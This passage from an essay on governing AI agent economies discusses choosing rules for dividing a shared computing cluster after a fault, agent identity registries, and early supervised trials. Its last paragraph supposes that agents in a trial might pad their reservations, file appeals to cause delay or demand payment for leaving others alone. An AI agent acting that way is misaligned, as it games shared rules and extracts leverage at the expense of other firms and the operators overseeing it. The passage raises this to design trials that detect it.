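After the fault, Alder would argue for equal losses, which give it 333 processors, while Birch and Cedar would prefer equal awards. The working half of the cluster might stand idle while they argued, and the firm that could wait longest would have the most bargaining power. A rule in the original contract avoids these problems. When the firms signed, none of them knew which would have a deadline on the night of the fault or which could wait longest.

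But they knew roughly how large their claims would be, so Alder would have preferred equal losses at that stage too. A better time to choose the rule is before anyone reserves anything. The operator could publish it as a standard term, and firms that disliked it could reserve a different amount, pay for extra protection or go elsewhere. The choice also has to bind the firms. In Vienna, the students' early private judgments of fairness had no visible effect on their later bargaining.

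There are broader reasons to act early. Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to develop by accident, with close links to the human economy, unless people design something else. Firms that come to profit from having no registry will have reason to oppose one. Chan and colleagues argue that identity systems are useful only if others recognise them, which favours starting before incompatible systems spread.

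The organisations best placed to write early rules already own the computing power and build the agents. They might favour prior use, set deposits that small firms can't afford, or run the registry themselves. Nobody knows what agents will be like in ten years, so early rules may also fit badly. For example, they might assume one owner per agent when agents from several companies routinely work as a group. Chan and colleagues point out that some infrastructure, such as devices for enforcing complex agreements between agents, can wait until agents can make them.

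Firms can make some parts of a registry permanent before others. They could agree now on how to identify holders, check signatures and hear appeals, since almost any later system would need these procedures. They could set the shares for only a year or two. They could keep a rule for shortages until a fixed review date, but not change it during a shortage, because each firm would then know which change would favour it.

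Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, such as with a campus electricity grid or a single farming district's water supply. A trial with a shared cluster could include planned shutdowns at times the firms don't know in advance. The organisers could then see whether agents had padded their reservations, filed appeals to cause delay, or demanded payment for leaving others alone.
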